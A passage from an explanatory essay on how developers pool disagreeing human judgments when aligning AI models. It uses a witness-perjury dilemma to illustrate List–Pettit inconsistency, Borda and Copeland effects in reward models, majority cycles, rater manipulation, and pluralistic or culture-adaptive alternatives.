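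Asking each person about both injuries would reveal the problem. If different people answered the two versions, the figures would be the same as if nobody cared about the injury. But if the same people answered both, at least 15% of Fiona's group would switch from lying to refusing, and at least 15% of Dominique's would switch the other way. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys results of this kind. With only one comparison per person, an indifferent population looks the same as one split between strong opposing preferences. Two comparisons per person are enough, under fairly mild assumptions, to identify which types of people there are and how common each is.

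### Three judges who contradict themselves together

Pooled judgments can also be logically inconsistent. Suppose three people agree that the passenger should lie if and only if his friend has a claim to his protection and such a claim outweighs an oath.

| | The friend has a claim | Such a claim outweighs an oath | The passenger should lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge B | Yes | No | No |
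| Judge C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

B thinks the friend has a claim but that nothing outweighs an oath. C thinks a friend's claim could outweigh an oath, but that this friend lost his by speeding. Each judge is consistent, but majorities accept both premises and reject the conclusion that follows from them.

Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that the fault isn't peculiar to majority voting. Their theorem concerns a group of two or more people who judge at least two separate propositions and the conjunction of the two, along with the negations. It shows that no procedure can meet all of these conditions:

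- It works for every combination of consistent individual judgments.
- It gives everyone's judgments the same influence.
- It decides every proposition by the same rule, looking only at who accepts that proposition.
- The group's judgments are complete and consistent, and include whatever follows from them.

The proof is short for three judges. If every judge counts equally and the same rule covers every proposition, the group's verdict on a proposition can depend only on how many judges accept it. In the table, two judges accept each premise and two accept that the passenger should not lie. If two votes are enough, the group accepts both premises but denies the conclusion that he should lie, which is inconsistent. If two votes aren't enough, the group rejects both premises. It must then accept the negation of each, which has one vote, so one vote must be enough. The conclusion that he should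 lie also has one vote, so the group accepts it despite rejecting both premises it depends on, which is also inconsistent.

A group can avoid the contradiction by giving up the condition that it treat all the propositions alike. It could vote only on the premises and draw the conclusion from them, or it could vote only on the conclusion. The same three judges would advise the passenger to lie under the first method and not to lie under the second.

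Developers face a version of this choice. They can let the public vote on principles one at a time and then train a model to apply them, which amounts to voting on the premises, or they can collect ratings of finished answers, which amounts to voting on the conclusion. Halpern and colleagues point out that a written constitution is itself the product of aggregation, so writing one doesn't avoid the problem.

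The theorem doesn't show how often the contradiction occurs. List later showed that majorities stay consistent if people can be lined up so that, on every proposition, those who accept it are on one side and those who reject it are on the other. Stouffer and Toby could rank their students on one scale, which is mildly encouraging. But the scale ranked students by their choices, and the contradiction arises from people's reasons. B and C would both have refused to lie, so the questionnaire wouldn't have distinguished between them.

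### How preference training counts votes

Developers often pool judgments by training a model on them rather than by holding a vote. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters mark which of two answers to the same request they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to give each answer a single score that predicts these choices. Developers then train the assistant further to favour answers with high scores.

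The usual way to fit the scores, the Bradley–Terry model, assumes that if answers *a* and *b* have scores *u*(*a*) and *u*(*b*), the probability that a rater prefers *a* is

e^*u*(*a*) / (e^*u*(*a*) + e^*u*(*b*)).

This treats disagreement as noise around one true set of scores. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) asked what happens when the raters really disagree and the reward model has no information about who they are. They call such missing information hidden context, which includes the rater's identity and the instructions the rater was following.

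They proved that the scores then rank answers by their Borda count, named after an eighteenth-century voting rule. An answer's Borda count is its average chance of winning a comparison with another answer. The scores give this ranking because the fitting procedure adjusts each score until the answer's predicted average win rate equals its actual one. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the highest-scoring answer wins most often on average.

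Suppose that 55 of 100 raters rank the passenger telling the court the truth, 35, first, avoiding the question second, and swearing to 20 last. The other 45 rank avoiding the question first, swearing to 20 second, and telling the truth last.

| Answer | Against "35" | Against avoiding | Against "20" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the court 35 | | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| Avoid giving a speed | 45% | | 100% | 72.5% |
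| Swear to 20 | 45% | 0% | | 22.5% |

A majority prefers telling the truth to either evasion or perjury, but the reward model gives evasion the highest score because everyone prefers it to perjury. Halpern and colleagues describe this as favouring breadth of acceptability over depth of support. It often produces sensible compromises, but a compromise about what to say under oath may be a way of misleading the court.

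Training the assistant on the scores can also exaggerate a small difference. If raters choose between two answers and prefer refusal by 60 to 40, the scores differ by ln(60/40), or about 0.41. In Halpern and colleagues' idealised formula, training multiplies the model's original odds of refusing by e^(0.41*β*), where *β* sets how strongly training favours higher scores. A pretrained model that already refuses 60% of the time would then refuse 69% of the time with *β* at 1. With *β* at 10 it would refuse about 99% of the time, so its answers would barely reflect the raters' disagreement.

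### Small changes that alter the winner

In the example with three testimonies, evasion wins because the raters also compared it with a lie that none of them ranked first. If the developer never shows them the lie, truth beats evasion by 55 to 45. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) makes the general point that the learned scores depend on which comparisons are in the dataset.

Paraphrases can also change the ranking, because a model that generates candidate answers may produce the same testimony in many wordings. If it produced nine versions of the truthful answer and raters were indifferent between them, the truthful answers would narrowly overtake the evasive one, although no rater had changed their mind. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives near-duplicates less weight, but someone still has to decide how similar two answers must be to count as near-duplicates.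 That decision is difficult here because "he was going at least 35" and "I couldn't say exactly" might be the only difference between two long statements.

How the developer processes the labels can have the same effect. Some developers collect several labels for each pair and keep only the majority's choice. Halpern and colleagues report that the scores then follow the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many of their contests they win. Truth wins both of its contests, so it comes first. *Differential Voting* (2026) shows that the voting rule also depends on the loss function, the formula that measures how badly the scores fit the data. An engineer could therefore change the model's advice about perjury through a seemingly technical decision.

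Raters who understood the rule could exploit it. If the 55 who prefer the truth pretended to prefer perjury to evasion, evasion's average would fall from 72.5% to 45% and truth would win with 55%. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that voting theorists have long known of this weakness in the Borda count, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) adds that contributors could also influence the result by choosing which comparisons to provide. Most paid raters probably don't know how their labels are combined, so the danger is greater where organised groups supply the feedback.

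The Borda count can't put a dominated option first if "dominated" means that everyone prefers some other option and each rater is consistent. Any rater who prefers the worse option to some third option also prefers the better one to it, so the better one must win more often. *AllotNet* (2026), which models judgments about humanitarian aid, therefore goes too far if it uses "dominated" in this sense when it claims that the count can put a dominated option first. A reward model, however, can in some cases rank one answer above another that every rater preferred. Halpern and colleagues explain that this happens because the same parameters have to produce the scores of every answer, so the scores can't be set independently.

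### Majorities that go round in a circle

Some sets of preferences have no majority winner at all. Suppose three equal groups of raters rank the testimonies as follows.

| Group | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tell the court 35 | Avoid giving a speed | Swear to 20 |
| 2 | Avoid giving a speed | Swear to 20 | Tell the court 35 |
| 3 | Swear to 20 | Tell the court 35 | Avoid giving a speed |

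Three equal groups of raters might disagree about what a witness should do when the truth would hurt a friend. Group 1 ranks truth first, then evasion, then perjury. Group 2 ranks evasion first, then perjury, then truth. Group 3 ranks perjury first, then truth, then evasion. Two of the three groups therefore prefer truth to evasion, two prefer evasion to perjury, and two prefer perjury to truth. Whichever option the model advises, two thirds of the raters would have preferred the same alternative.

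*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result that such cycles become almost certain as the number of raters grows, but this can't be true of every choice. If raters rank three answers at random, the chance of a cycle approaches only about 9% as their number grows. Cycles become likely when there are a great many answers to compare, as with open-ended requests. In the passenger case, cycles would be rare if people saw the three testimonies as points on a line from honest to loyal, because then nobody would put the middle one last. Group 3 would have to be quite large to produce a cycle.

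One response is to have the model choose its answer at random, using a lottery that no other lottery over the answers can beat by majority preference. In the cycle above, each testimony would have a one-third chance. When one answer beats all the others, as truth does among the 55 and 45, the lottery always picks it. Halpern and colleagues report that when each rater makes only one comparison, no rule has a better worst-case guarantee for raters' total satisfaction. This method is reasonable for choosing between songs, but a passenger deciding whether to commit perjury may not accept advice chosen at random.

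### How strongly people feel

Comparisons record which answer a rater prefers but not how much the rater cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most users are well off and would slightly prefer not to read about a grant for poor families, so training teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less, which greatly harms the few who need it. They also proved that no method can always recover average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

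*The Sign Estimator* (2025) finds a related effect when each rater's preferences are weights on features of the answers and those features follow a bell-shaped distribution. The learned weights are an average of the raters' weights that discounts raters with strong preferences. Someone who rejects perjury in every comparison has less influence, relative to the strength of their preference, than someone who is nearly indifferent.

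For honesty and loyalty, this has both a drawback and a benefit. The pedestrian has far more at stake than most people who would rate the model's answer, but if he were among the raters, his strong preference would have little effect. Giving more weight to strong feelings, however, would also give more influence to fanatics and people who exaggerate, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

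Their own remedy is to have the reward model learn a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. A wide range suggests that raters disagree about the answer for reasons the data doesn't record. They tested this on data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. In one version of the method, the answers accounted for 89% of the variation in scores in the helpfulness data and 77% in the harmlessness data, but only 53% in the combined data, so the method had detected the hidden disagreement. They then judged each answer by the low end of its range. With another version of the method, the reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one in 13% of cases, down from 25% under ordinary training, but it became slightly worse at recognising helpful answers.

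The same caution might have an unwelcome effect on the passenger's question. Judging an answer by the low end of its range of scores means avoiding whatever some raters hate. In the example with 55 and 45 raters, evasive testimony is the only kind that nobody ranks last. The range would show a developer that raters disagree about perjury for a friend, but the developer would still have to decide what to do about it.

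### Presenting several views

Proposals for pluralistic alignment would preserve disagreement in what the model says. The model might describe the main views about lying for a friend, or vary its answer, giving each view in proportion to how many people hold it. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) develops the proportional approach, on the grounds that always choosing the Borda winner conceals a lack of consensus.

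Explaining both sides works less well when someone asks the model to act. If the passenger wants a statement saying that the car was going 20, the model either writes it or doesn't. Defenders of this approach can reply that most people who bring a model a moral problem want help thinking about it, and that the passenger is the one who has to take the oath and live with his friend afterwards. That is a good reason to explain both sides when he asks for advice, but it doesn't settle what the model should do when he asks for the statement. The developer also has to choose which views to include, and if a view needs many supporters to qualify, the developer must again decide whom to count.

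### Adapting to the user's culture

A developer could instead make some of the hidden context visible. *AllotNet* learns several sets of priorities and weights them using information about a person. In the severity example, a method like this could learn both groups' rules. However, *AllotNet*'s validation used an artificial population with built-in differences, so it can show that the method finds groups that exist, but not that real cultures form such groups.

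Nationality is a poor guide to how people answer the passenger dilemma. With the population weights used above, a model that always recommended refusal would match 60% of people, while one that gave each country its own majority's answer would match about 62%. The gain is small because more than half of the people who would side with the friend live in countries where most people wouldn't, especially India. A model that adapted by country would also advise the 47% of Chinese respondents who counted as universalists to side with the friend.

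Better information about each user would raise the figure, but it wouldn't answer the most serious objection, which is that the pedestrian has the same broken leg whether the witness comes from Zurich or Caracas, and he never gets to tell the model about his own culture. Defenders of adaptation might reply that a single answer for everyone isn't neutral either, because it usually comes from whoever wrote most of the training text. They can also limit the model to adapting to how fair the court is and how harsh the prison is, which affect what the lie would do to everyone involved, and not to how popular perjury is. That would be enough adaptation if Anna and Luis share one idea of goodness, but it would leave Luis dissatisfied if they rank honesty and loyalty differently.

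### Choosing a rule

The developer can also stop pooling judgments and adopt a rule, such as one that forbids the model to help anyone deceive a court. A single author can ensure that the premises and the conclusion are consistent. Users know in advance what the model will do, and critics have a specific text to criticize.

Many people will reject whatever rule the developer chooses. On the population-weighted figures, two people in five would disagree with a rule against perjury for a friend, and the company that wrote it may have consulted none of them. The best reply is that a limit on what the model will do needn't be a judgment about what everyone else should do. A human notary can refuse to prepare a false statement without claiming that the person who wants it is wicked, and that person can still write it himself. The reply is weaker if nearly everyone relies on a few models for legal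 help, because their developers then decide the matter for people who have nowhere else to go.

A company could consult the public about the rule and avoid the three judges' mistake by asking people to choose between complete policies, each with its reasons and its consequences for particular cases, so that every option on the ballot was consistent. With three or more policies, majorities could still prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. The company would need a method for breaking such a cycle, and it should publish that method before anyone votes so that it can't later pick whichever one gives the answer it wants.
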